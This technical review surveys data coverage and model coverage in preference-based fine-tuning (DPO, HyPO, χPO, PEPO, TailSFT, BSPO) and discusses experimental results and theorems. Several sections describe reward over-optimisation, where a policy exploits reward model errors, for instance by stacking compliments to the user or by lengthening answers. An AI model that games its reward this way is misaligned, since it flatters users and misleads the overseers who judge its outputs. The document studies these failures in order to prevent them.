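Song and colleagues tested a fix for DPO called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It fits the recorded comparisons in the same way as DPO. During training, it also samples new responses from the policy and uses them to penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. These responses don't need labels.

The summarisation models mentioned earlier come from this test. They belong to Pythia, a family of open language models, and were trained on about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4 judged their summaries on 600 examples. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for the win rates.

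| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

HyPO stays closer to the reference policy than DPO and writes better summaries, as the theory suggests. The improvement is clearer for the larger model. For the smaller one, it is less than twice the standard deviation of either method. In a separate test on general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO lowered the score on the MT-Bench conversation benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

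The experiment is weaker evidence about coverage, because it compared two training methods on the same data and never varied what the data covered. The summarisation comparisons also date from 2020, three years before the Pythia models, so the reference policy can't have written the responses. The KL column therefore measures distance from the reference policy, not from the data. HyPO still did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model. Song and colleagues suggest that their theory may miss part of the explanation, such as the reward model generalising better.

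Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the same summarisation dataset, varying both λ and the number of passes through the data.

| λ | Passes | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of λ = 0.05 and one pass over the training data, the methods perform about equally well. When the penalty is weak and training is long, DPO collapses and χPO mostly doesn't. This contrast is better evidence that the form of the penalty matters, because the two losses differ in little else. But χPO also lost more than 8 points between one pass and four at λ = 0.05, so it reduces overoptimisation without eliminating it.

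### When nobody knows the data distribution

Calculating the ratio requires the probability of a response under the distribution that supplied the data, and the people training the model often can't find that probability. UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the Llama 3 test, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that χPO's guarantee doesn't apply in such cases.

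Their alternative, PEPO, measures uncertainty by the disagreement between models. It splits the comparisons into L separate sets and trains a DPO-like policy on each. For every response, it takes the lowest of the L probabilities, after an adjustment for each prompt, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If three policies give a response adjusted probabilities of 20%, 15% and 0.1%, PEPO uses 0.1% before rescaling. It can sample without adding up the probabilities of all possible responses by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by that policy's own value. When the policies disagree strongly, PEPO rejects most drafts and takes longer to answer.

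Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee in which the loss shrinks like

√( C* e^R |X| |A|² / N ),

ignoring logarithms, where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| the number of possible responses and N the number of comparisons. C* is the average ratio between the comparison policy and the data distribution. Coverage is therefore still a ratio of probabilities, but PEPO doesn't need to know it.

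The guarantee is vacuous for language, because with 10^1000 possible responses, |A|² is 10^2000. The theorem also requires more than 16,000 policies, whereas the experiments used two or three and combined their probabilities token by token, which takes less compute. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, PEPO's best version still beat the initial model in 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, against 70.7% and 82.8% for the best version of χPO. Barla and colleagues take this as evidence that the theorem's setting, in which each response has a separate reward, may be accurate enough for practice. That is hard to accept, because in that setting comparisons give no information about a response that nobody compared. More likely, the networks generalise similarly where the comparisons are informative and differently elsewhere. No guarantee yet covers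 both general neural networks and an unknown data distribution.

### Long responses and different wordings

Even with a known distribution, the ratio grows with length. The logarithm of C^π is at least as large as the KL divergence, because the log of an average is never below the average of the logs. With 93,000 comparisons, a single-policy guarantee that divides C^π by the number of comparisons is therefore vacuous once the comparison policy's KL divergence exceeds 11.4, even if every other factor equals 1. All four summarisation policies of Song and colleagues have KL divergences well above 11.4, although their summaries are short.

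The ratio also does not account for meaning. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy except in 20 places, where it always picks a synonym that the reference policy picks 10% of the time. The ratio is 10^20, so the response counts as uncovered, though a reader may think it is as good as the original. The best response in Song and colleagues' simulation with features, which nobody had compared, also counts as uncovered.

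Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use a condition that can recognise such cases. They take any two reward functions that the learner might consider, and compare how far these disagree on one response with how far they disagree on the reference policy's responses in general:

(squared disagreement on the response) / (mean squared disagreement under π_ref) ≤ D².

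The version of D² for preference data first removes any constant difference between reward functions on each prompt, since comparisons can't reveal it. If every candidate reward function gives a response and its paraphrase the same score, the paraphrase does not raise D², however improbable it is.

Neither this condition nor local KL-ball coverage implies the other. In the earlier example with one bad response, two reward functions may score that response 0 and 10 but agree on everything else. Their squared disagreement is 100 on that response and 0.01 on average, so D² is at least 10,000. Yet a policy close to the reference policy can have a ratio near 1 everywhere.

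Zhao and colleagues also show that coverage measured by D² can require fewer labels. Their method labels some responses from the reference policy, trains an intermediate policy, then labels that policy's responses and trains again. To come within g of the best KL-penalised policy, it needs a number of labels of order D²/λ² + 1/(λg). Under local KL-ball coverage, their bound is C_KL/(λg), and they calculate that the guarantee of Song and colleagues corresponds to C_KL²/g². With λ = 0.1, g = 0.01, and both D² and C_KL set to 1,000, the three bounds are about 100,000, 1 million and 10 billion labels, ignoring constants. The reduction depends on labelling new responses from the intermediate policy, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

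A low ratio can also mislead. It limits how much the reward model's average error can grow when the policy changes, but that error may already be large. The error may also be small on average but large on an unusual kind of prompt, and even a ratio of 1 would not reveal this.

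## How does this differ from a model covering good answers?

Data coverage concerns whether the comparisons support reliable judgements about what the model writes. Researchers also say that a language model itself has good or bad coverage. This *model coverage* depends on whether the model gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them.

Suppose a developer wants a model that translates into Welsh. A reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons of Welsh translations, judged by professional translators, can probably recognise a good one. But a language model trained almost entirely on English might write a good translation once in a billion attempts. The developer would then have data coverage without model coverage, and more comparisons wouldn't help because the reward model would have nothing good to select. A large multilingual model might translate well one time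 in three. If all the comparisons are between English summaries, however, they offer little evidence about which of its Welsh translations are good. In that case the developer has model coverage but lacks data coverage, and generating more samples wouldn't help.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because the same ratio can measure both. If the reference policy wrote the compared responses, as Song and colleagues assume, a low ratio for the best policy means both that the data cover its responses and that the reference policy is reasonably likely to write them. When the comparisons come from people or other models, one can be true without the other.

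### The coverage profile and best-of-N sampling

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure model coverage against a target distribution π that produces good answers. For a model π̂, the *coverage profile* is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

where the response y comes from the target. It is the share of the target's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a lower value means better coverage. Here is an example with one prompt:

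| Answer | Target's probability | Model's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| B | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| C | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The model puts the remaining 69% of its probability on answers the target never gives. Cov_10 is 40%, because B and C both have ratios above 10. Cov_100 is 10%, and the profile is zero above N = 1,000.

Chen and colleagues analyse best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, with a correct reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They prove that Cov_N governs its shortfall against the target. One way to see why is to consider a procedure that accepts each of the model's responses with probability ratio/N, or with certainty if its ratio is above N. This accepts at most about one response in N. The accepted responses follow the target distribution, except that those with ratios above N appear too rarely. Best-of-N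 returns a response at least as good as any accepted one, so it can fall short of the target only because those high-ratio responses appear too rarely or because it drew too few responses.

According to the guarantee in *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026), if Cov_N is at most one half, 2N log(1/ε) draws bring the expected reward to within Cov_N + ε of the target's. With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 draws, after which the model in the table would succeed at most 11 percentage points less often than the target.

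A matching lower bound holds only in the worst case, and the profile can be much too pessimistic. For example, if A, B and C are all correct, ten draws include A 97% of the time, even though Cov_10 is 40%. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning tasks, where many derivations lead to the same answer. They suggest a version of the profile that uses only the probability of the final answer.

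### Why a large KL divergence need not mean poor coverage

The KL divergence between the target and the model is the average of the log-ratio over the target's responses. (The KL penalty in preference training averages over the policy's own responses instead.) The coverage profile records how often that log-ratio reaches log N. Chen and colleagues connect the two with a bound for N ≥ e:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) ≤ KL(π ‖ π̂) / log(N/e).

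With a KL divergence of 2 and N = 1,000, the limit is 2/5.9, or 34%. Lowering it to 10% would take an N of about 1.3 billion. If the KL divergence is 20, the limit at N = 1,000 is 3.4, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

Such large KL divergences are normal for long responses. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with one adjustable parameter. Any method that uses n examples to choose a model from this family can, at least a quarter of the time, end up with a KL divergence of H/(4n) or more, where H is the response length. But for simple families of the same type, ordinary next-token training gives a coverage profile that shrinks roughly as 1/n and depends on response length only logarithmically, assuming the family contains the target distribution.

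KL divergence and the coverage profile treat severe failures differently. Suppose a model matches the target except on 1% of prompts, where it gives every token of the right response half the probability it should. These prompts add 0.69 to the KL divergence for 100-token responses and 6.9 for 1,000-token responses, but the coverage profile at N = 1,000 is 1% in both cases. Longer responses can still worsen the profile, because slight errors at every token multiply. For richer families, the bound depends on how many tokens involve a real choice, and in the worst case that number grows with length.

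Chen and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task whose target distribution they know exactly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to write a path through a layered graph with dead ends. A simple local rule is enough to avoid the dead ends, but the target distribution over valid paths follows a harder rule that depends on the whole graph. When they lengthened the paths, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the coverage profile ended at about the same level.

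Another experiment used a mix of two kinds of graph, one more common than the other. KL divergence fell throughout training, but Cov_N fell and then rose again because the model kept improving on the common kind at the expense of the rare one. For large N, Cov_N was a better predictor than KL divergence of how often N samples would include a correct path. For small N, the two were about equally good.

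Outside such artificial tasks, the profile is mostly theoretical. Chen and colleagues emphasise that in general nobody can estimate it or the KL divergence, because both require the target's probability for each response and a dataset provides only samples. An exception is distillation, where the target is a teacher model with known probabilities. Otherwise, developers can measure cross-entropy, the average of −log π̂(y|x) over the data, but this only gives an upper limit on the KL divergence.

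Chen and colleagues offer a practical way to choose among saved versions of a model. For each version, they find the rival that gives at least N times as much probability to the largest share of the data, and they pick the version for which this share is smallest. On the graph task, this method picked better versions for repeated sampling than choosing the version with the lowest KL divergence did.

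### How training can destroy coverage

Best-of-N always samples from the same model, but reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes as it learns, so good initial coverage may not last. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of coverage *coverage collapse*. It measures coverage by the average number of samples needed to find one of the best responses, so a lower number is again better.

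The algorithm they study is REINFORCE, the basis of the methods that developers commonly use. In its simplest form, each response has a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A training step changes each score by

learning rate × the response's probability × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose the policy writes an excellent response (reward 1) one time in six, a good response (reward 0.9) half the time, and one of a thousand useless responses (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.62. For each unit of learning rate, the excellent response's score rises by 0.064 and the good one's by 0.142, because the policy writes the good one three times as often. A response becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise, which is 0.081 here. The average reward therefore goes up while the excellent response becomes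 less likely.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that such losses can become extreme. In their constructed problem, the base model needs at most six samples on average to find a best response. During training, that number and the number of training steps both become exponentially large in 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best possible reward. This happens even with exact gradients, so noisy estimates aren't the cause. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to come close to the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after coverage has collapsed.

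One remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly reset the reference policy to the latest policy, so that many small improvements add up. If training solves each round accurately enough, the shortfall after T rounds is at most λ log(2C)/T, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty and C is the base model's average number of samples. For C = 6 and λ = 1, about 250 rounds reduce the shortfall to 0.01. On most prompts, the policy also keeps writing the best responses at least half as often as the base model did.

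The collapse theorem concerns a single constructed prompt, so it shows that collapse can happen, not that it is common. The complete guarantees for practical algorithms with resets assume a simplified model whose features stay fixed during training.

Coverage can also fall before reinforcement learning, during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example responses. This training keeps raising the probability of examples the model is already likely to write, which can lower the probability of other correct responses. Malladi and colleagues propose a method called TailSFT, which records how well the starting model predicts each example. At each training step, it skips the examples in the batch whose predictions have improved most since the start.

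They tested TailSFT on OLMo-3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in 18 combinations of training data and maths or coding benchmark. They used pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct, as a stand-in for coverage. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 combinations, by as much as 16.8 points, though some of the gains were within the variation between runs. Its effect on the accuracy of a single sample was mixed.

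To predict where TailSFT would help, Malladi and colleagues define a *coverage ratio*. They consider problems where the base model has a 5% to 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 samples. If the success rate for a single sample is p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^16. The ratio is the total decrease in this chance across problems under standard fine-tuning, divided by the total increase. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers p from 10% to 2% on one problem and raises it from 15% to 60% on another. Average accuracy rises from 12.5% to 31%. But the chance of success within 16 samples drops by 54 points on the first problem and rises by only 7 on the second, so the coverage ratio is about 7. In the 11 combinations with a ratio above 1, TailSFT improved coverage of these problems in ten and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also helped in several combinations with a lower ratio.

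Malladi and colleagues then applied the same reinforcement learning to models from both kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives single-sample accuracy on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard, before | TailSFT, before | Standard, after | TailSFT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 53.0% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder | 55.4% | 54.6% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
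| OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3% | 55.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

The TailSFT models started behind and finished ahead. TailSFT also did better in two comparisons on maths problems, by 1.2 and 2.6 points. Coverage is a plausible explanation, but TailSFT may also change other things about a model.

### Adding or removing a behaviour

A more direct test changes how often a model produces one particular answer before reinforcement learning starts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this with a film quotation in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They fine-tuned some models to produce the quotation more often and others to avoid it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only responses that contained the exact words. Each entry shows how often the model produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning, measured on 10,000 samples.

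| Model | Quotation added | Unmodified | Quotation suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Qwen3-8B is the largest of these models, but it learned nothing without help because it never produced the quotation and so never received a reward.

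Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 128 samples for each measurement. They rewarded only the right final answer. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 85.9% when the model had first been trained on the solution, but only from 3.9% to 10.2% for the unmodified model. Qwen2-7B had mastered the quotation from a similar starting rate of 3.5%, so no single starting rate marks where this training begins to work.

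Initial coverage matters less when the reward gives partial credit. Clay and colleagues had another language model award points for five intermediate steps, and the unmodified model's accuracy on the problem rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the unmodified model could already solve the problem some of the time. The model with the suppressed answer earned more partial credit during training but still gave no correct final answers.

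### When a reward model chooses the answer

Chen and colleagues assume the reward is correct, and the experiments with code, maths and quotations mostly used answers that a program could check. With a learned reward model, drawing more samples finds more good answers but also more answers that the reward model misjudges. Suppose a language model writes a good answer once in 100 attempts and, once in 10,000, a bad answer that the reward model scores above all the good ones. In tens of thousands of samples, the highest-scoring answer will probably be a bad one.

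| Samples | Good answer returned, exact checker | Good answer returned, reward model | Overrated answer returned, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

The model covers good answers equally well in every row. The reward model becomes a worse guide because a larger sample is more likely to include its rare mistake. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in best-of-n sampling, where the quality of responses rose and then fell as n grew. Weak model coverage makes data coverage more important, because a developer must draw more samples when good answers are rare, and rarer mistakes can then spoil the result. Comparisons are unlikely to reveal a mistake this rare unless annotators see thousands of responses to similar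 prompts.

The remedies for poor model coverage carry a similar risk. Resetting the reference policy lets a policy move further in total from the base model, and so perhaps further from the responses that annotators compared. A reward model gives every response a graded score, which could guide a policy towards answers it rarely writes, as partial credit did on the maths problem. But Clay and colleagues could design their partial credit around a known solution, whereas a reward model's scores for half-right answers may be unreliable if there is little evidence behind them.

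## Should coverage be judged token by token?

If a policy always picks a synonym that has a 10% probability under the data distribution, and does this in 20 places, the whole-response ratio can be 10^20. Judged token by token, the response still looks well covered, because each synonym is a plausible continuation even though the combination is new.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) defines the *support* of a next-token distribution as the set of tokens with nonzero probability in a given context, and interprets it as the set of plausible continuations. A response has *token-level support* if each of its tokens is in the support given the tokens before it. An enormous number of new responses can meet this condition. If three tokens are plausible at every step, about 10^95 responses of 200 tokens have token-level support.

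The case for judging coverage token by token is clearest for tokens that never occur in the data. *Saffron-1* (2025) describes a reward model that scores every possible next token at once, using a separate adjustable number (a bias) for each. If a token never appears in the training data, training never adjusts its bias, so its score depends partly on an arbitrary starting value. The paper therefore limits the search for good responses to tokens that did appear. But this rule ignores context, so with English training data it would exclude most Chinese characters but allow any familiar English word anywhere, even in an unrelated sentence.

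### How Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization works

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test that takes the prefix into account. Token a is supported after prefix s if β(a|s), the probability that a follows s in the reward model's training data, is greater than zero. The paper's method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), trains the language model to avoid unsupported tokens.

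It does so by changing how reinforcement learning values each token. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after choosing token a at prefix s and then following the current policy. The standard Bellman equation calculates this from the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next tokens a′),

where s′ is the prefix with a added. BSPO keeps this equation for supported tokens. For an unsupported token, it ignores the reward model and sets Q(s, a) to Q_min, a value at least as low as any token could really have.

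Suppose that after some prefix, the policy chooses a supported token B 90% of the time and an unsupported token C 10% of the time. The reward model would give the finished response a score of 3 after B and 9 after C. Without discounting, the standard value of reaching this prefix is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6, and training shifts the policy towards C. If C is instead valued at Q_min = −15, the figure Dai and colleagues use, the value of the prefix is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−15) = 1.2, and training shifts the policy towards B. Earlier tokens that lead to this prefix also lose value, even if they are supported. Once the policy stops choosing C, the value of the prefix returns to 3, the reward model's score for the response after B.

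Dai and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a policy uses only supported tokens, the altered equation gives those tokens the same values as the standard one. They also prove that with exact values, each round of training improves the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every move away from the reference policy, including moves towards responses that the reward model can judge accurately.

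"Best" here means best according to the reward model. The proof shows that BSPO finds the highest-scoring supported policy, but whether that policy is good depends on how accurately the reward model scores supported responses, which is an empirical question.

To estimate β, Dai and colleagues keep the language model's next-token output, or head, alongside the one that produces the reward model's score. The training loss of this two-headed model, called ScoreLM, is

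preference loss + 0.01 × next-token loss,

where the second term rewards accurate prediction of the text in the preference data. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as well as standard reward models at all three sizes tested, and it adds little computation because both heads share the same network.

### The threshold that replaces zero

Softmax probabilities are never zero, so every token would count as supported under this definition. BSPO therefore treats a token as supported only if its estimated probability is above 10^−4.

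Dai and colleagues tried five thresholds. BSPO worked well at 10^−4, 10^−5 and 10^−6, but improved more slowly at 10^−3 and 10^−7. They suggest that the highest threshold excludes some acceptable tokens and the lowest admits some bad ones. A hundredfold range of good settings is reassuring in practice, although the theory does not determine where that range should lie.

A threshold on each token can also pass a response that is far less likely than one it fails. Suppose that in one 200-token response, every token has a probability of one in 5,000. In another, 199 tokens have a probability of 99% and the remaining one has a probability of one in 20,000. If the threshold is between one in 20,000 and one in 5,000, the first response passes and the second fails. Yet sampling from the data distribution would produce the second about once in 150,000 attempts, and the first about once in 10^740.

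Researchers who study text generation face the same problem of inferring the true support, the tokens whose true probability is above zero, from a model that never assigns a token zero probability. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives one condition under which a probability threshold is safe. If the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than some percentage, then a threshold of that percentage excludes every token outside the true support. This is because the tokens in the true support receive at least the rest of the model's probability, which leaves no more than that percentage for all the others together. A threshold of 10^−4 therefore has this guarantee only if the model underestimates no token by more than 0.01%. If it underestimated some tokens by 10%, the guarantee would require a threshold of 10%, which would exclude most of the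 words that make text varied.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A threshold of 10^−4 may still separate plausible tokens from implausible ones when the model is less accurate, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A fixed threshold works especially poorly when many continuations are reasonable. Suppose a story is about to give a character's surname, and 20,000 surnames are equally plausible. Each has a probability of one in 20,000, which is below BSPO's threshold. The prefix then has the value Q_min whatever comes next, and the policy learns to avoid introducing characters by surname. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) recommends cutting only words whose probability is also low relative to the rest of the distribution. A relative threshold would keep the surnames, because each is as likely as any other.

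Judging coverage token by token wouldn't protect a rare name that is the only correct answer. If a question concerns an obscure river, the data distribution may give the right name a probability of one in 50,000 and the name of a famous river a probability of 30%. BSPO then penalizes the correct name but not the wrong one. The reward model may be unable to tell which name is right, so caution about its score is reasonable. But assigning the minimum value is more than caution, because it trains the policy not to write the correct name.

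### Does support predict the reward model's mistakes?

Dai and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and treated its preferences as the truth. They used this gold model to relabel 30,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on them. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and collected the responses it wrote during training.

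They paired each response with the initial model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The table shows how often the two agreed on pairs of supported responses and on pairs of unsupported ones, for three runs with different random seeds.

| Run | Agreement on supported pairs | Agreement on unsupported pairs |
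|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Agreement on supported pairs was close to the proxy's accuracy on its ordinary test data. The share of unsupported responses also grew as training continued. Token-level support therefore helps predict when the proxy and the gold model will disagree, though the gap varies from 9 to 18 points.

The lower figures are harder to interpret because the gold standard is itself a model. A response unlike the proxy's training data may also be unlike the gold model's, in which case neither model's preference is very reliable. The two models may also share a mistake, such as favoring long answers, and the test then counts their agreement as accuracy. Human judges might find a larger or smaller gap.

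The gap could also have causes other than lack of support. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when PPO had had more time to find responses that the proxy overrates. Responses also grew towards the maximum length, and a longer response is more likely to include a token below the threshold. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of the same length, from the same stage of training, would separate these explanations better than averaging over the whole run.

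Even on supported pairs, the proxy disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time. BSPO keeps the policy where the reward model performs as well as usual, but the reward model still makes many errors there that training can exploit.

### What happened in training

The main experiment used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, as the policy, and proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The comparison methods were PPO with and without a KL penalty, a version of PPO that holds the proxy score near a chosen limit, and two methods that each use four reward models. One takes the lowest of the four scores, and the other subtracts a penalty when the scores disagree.

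With BSPO, the gold score kept rising at all three proxy sizes and ended higher than with any other method. Most of the other methods overoptimised. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences well beyond those where PPO with a KL penalty began to fail, which supports the claim that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of where the reward model works. The result held when Dai and colleagues added 15% label noise, and on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, where PPO began to overoptimise earlier.

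They also counted the unsupported tokens in each response. The count rose sharply under the older methods as overoptimisation set in, but stayed low under BSPO. The rise fits their explanation, but the low count under BSPO is much weaker evidence for it, because BSPO directly penalises those tokens and would reduce them whether or not they caused overoptimisation.

The gold model's scores might be biased towards BSPO, so Dai and colleagues ran a further test with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original UltraFeedback labels and optimised against it with each method. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's responses to those of the initial model.

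| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Only BSPO was still improving at the end. This is the best evidence for the method, because GPT-4o wasn't used in training and the labels didn't come from the gold model. But it doesn't include a comparison with KL-penalized PPO, which matters most to developers who already use a KL penalty.

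### The prefix is new as well

After the first sentence or two, the prefix before a token almost never appears in the data, so we can't count what followed it to determine whether the token is supported. β(a|s) is then the ScoreLM's estimate.

The estimate of β has to generalise for the method to be useful. A response has a probability above zero exactly when each of its tokens does, because token probabilities multiply. If β only recorded what follows each prefix in the dataset, only responses already in the dataset would be supported. Token-level support covers new text only because a language model estimates β and treats some prefixes as similar.

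That model learned mostly from its earlier training on general text, not from the comparisons. The next-token term in the ScoreLM's loss has a weight of only 0.01. Suppose all the comparisons are in English and a user asks a question in Welsh. A model with some Welsh in its earlier training will give ordinary Welsh words high probabilities in the answer, so the answer may pass as fully supported even though no annotator has compared any Welsh answers. β would then measure whether the text is fluent rather than whether the reward model can judge it.

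Dai and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They note that the reward model may be unable to reliably evaluate any response to a prompt unlike those in the preference data, and they leave this case for later work.

### Ordinary tokens can make a strange response

Even if β were accurate, a series of plausible choices could produce a response that the data do not prepare the reward model to judge. The simplest example is a false statement such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which contains no surprising token because people often make this mistake. Checking support can't reveal the error, and whether the reward model detects it depends on what it learned about capitals.

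A more serious problem is that a policy can repeat a choice that is acceptable in moderation. Suppose that one sentence in 20 in the compared responses compliments the user, and that annotators slightly preferred responses with a compliment. A policy could learn to write 20 sentences with a compliment in each. If each compliment begins with a token of probability 5%, that probability is 500 times BSPO's threshold. But if compliments occurred independently in the data distribution, 20 in a row would appear about once in 10^26 responses. Estimating β from the full prefix may not help, because a language model will assign a higher probability to a compliment when the prefix already contains ten. The reward model was trained on responses with only occasional compliments, so it may raise the score for each one.

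The threshold limits the whole-response ratio. If every token has a probability of at least 10^−4 under the data distribution, no policy can make a token more than 10,000 times as likely, but over 200 tokens the limit is 10^800.

Penalising changes in token probabilities, as developers do with the per-token KL penalty, doesn't fully solve this either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that for almost any penalty on the difference between two policies' action probabilities, there is some problem in which optimising a proxy reward with that penalty fails to improve the true reward, even though the two rewards are correlated under the original policy. One state in its example holds the agent until it chooses a particular action. In a state like that, lowering the chance of leaving from 1% to 0.1% per step is a small change to each choice, but it raises the average stay from 100 steps to 1,000.

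A policy can also make its responses much longer by choosing the end-of-response token slightly less often at each step, without using any unsupported token. BSPO's rule doesn't prevent this, because it restricts which tokens the policy may choose but not how often it chooses them. However, Dai and colleagues did not observe this failure with BSPO, whose responses stayed well short of the maximum length in their experiments, while PPO's approached it.

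### Can covering each step cover the whole?

A result in reinforcement learning theory appears to answer the composition objection. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare two kinds of coverage. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions. The trajectory coefficient C_traj is the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced the log. The state-action coefficient C_sa is the largest such ratio for a single state-action pair at any step.

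C_sa is never larger than C_traj and can be exponentially smaller. Imagine a game of 100 steps in which a player goes left or right at each step, and both choices lead to the same next position. The logged player chooses at random, and the new policy always goes left. The new policy is twice as likely to go left at each step, so C_sa is 2. It is 2^100 times as likely to produce the trajectory of 100 left turns, so C_traj is about 10^30.

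Jia and colleagues ask which coefficient matters when a learner sees only the total reward for each trajectory. It fits a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals. A small error in the totals might hide large errors at individual steps, such as +5 early on and −5 later, which cancel in the log but might not cancel for another policy. One would therefore expect to need trajectory coverage. Their *change of trajectory measure lemma* shows that state-action coverage is enough:

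average squared error under the new policy ≤ constant × H³ × C_sa × average squared error under the logged policy,

up to logarithmic factors, where the error is in the total and H is the number of steps. In the game, H³ × C_sa is 2 million, a vast improvement on 10^30.

The proof depends on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the player reached it. Suppose many routes lead to the same position and the learner's error up to that point differs between them. The rest of the game is independent of the route, so it can't consistently cancel those differences, and the errors in the totals must vary too. If the totals are nearly right, then the error up to any frequently visited position must be almost the same on every route, and the same reasoning applies to the error after it. Positions where this fails must be rare in the log. The new policy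 visits them at most C_sa times as often, so they are rare for it too. Everywhere else, the partial errors are small enough that their sum stays small.

The lemma assumes that the total reward is the sum of per-step rewards, each depending only on the current state and action. To get a learning guarantee from it, Jia and colleagues also assume that the set of reward functions being searched contains the true one. They extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and then to DPO.

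None of this helps when each prefix is its own state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, so the central step of the proof has no different routes to compare. Jia and colleagues note that state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage for language models that choose one token at a time. For a 200-token response, their bound is then 8 million times looser than multiplying the squared error by C_traj. They expect the advantage to appear in areas such as robotics, where a machine can reach the same position in many ways.

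The result doesn't support BSPO's test either, because β(a|s) doesn't measure how likely the prefix was. A policy can therefore pass the test at every step even when C_sa is extremely large.

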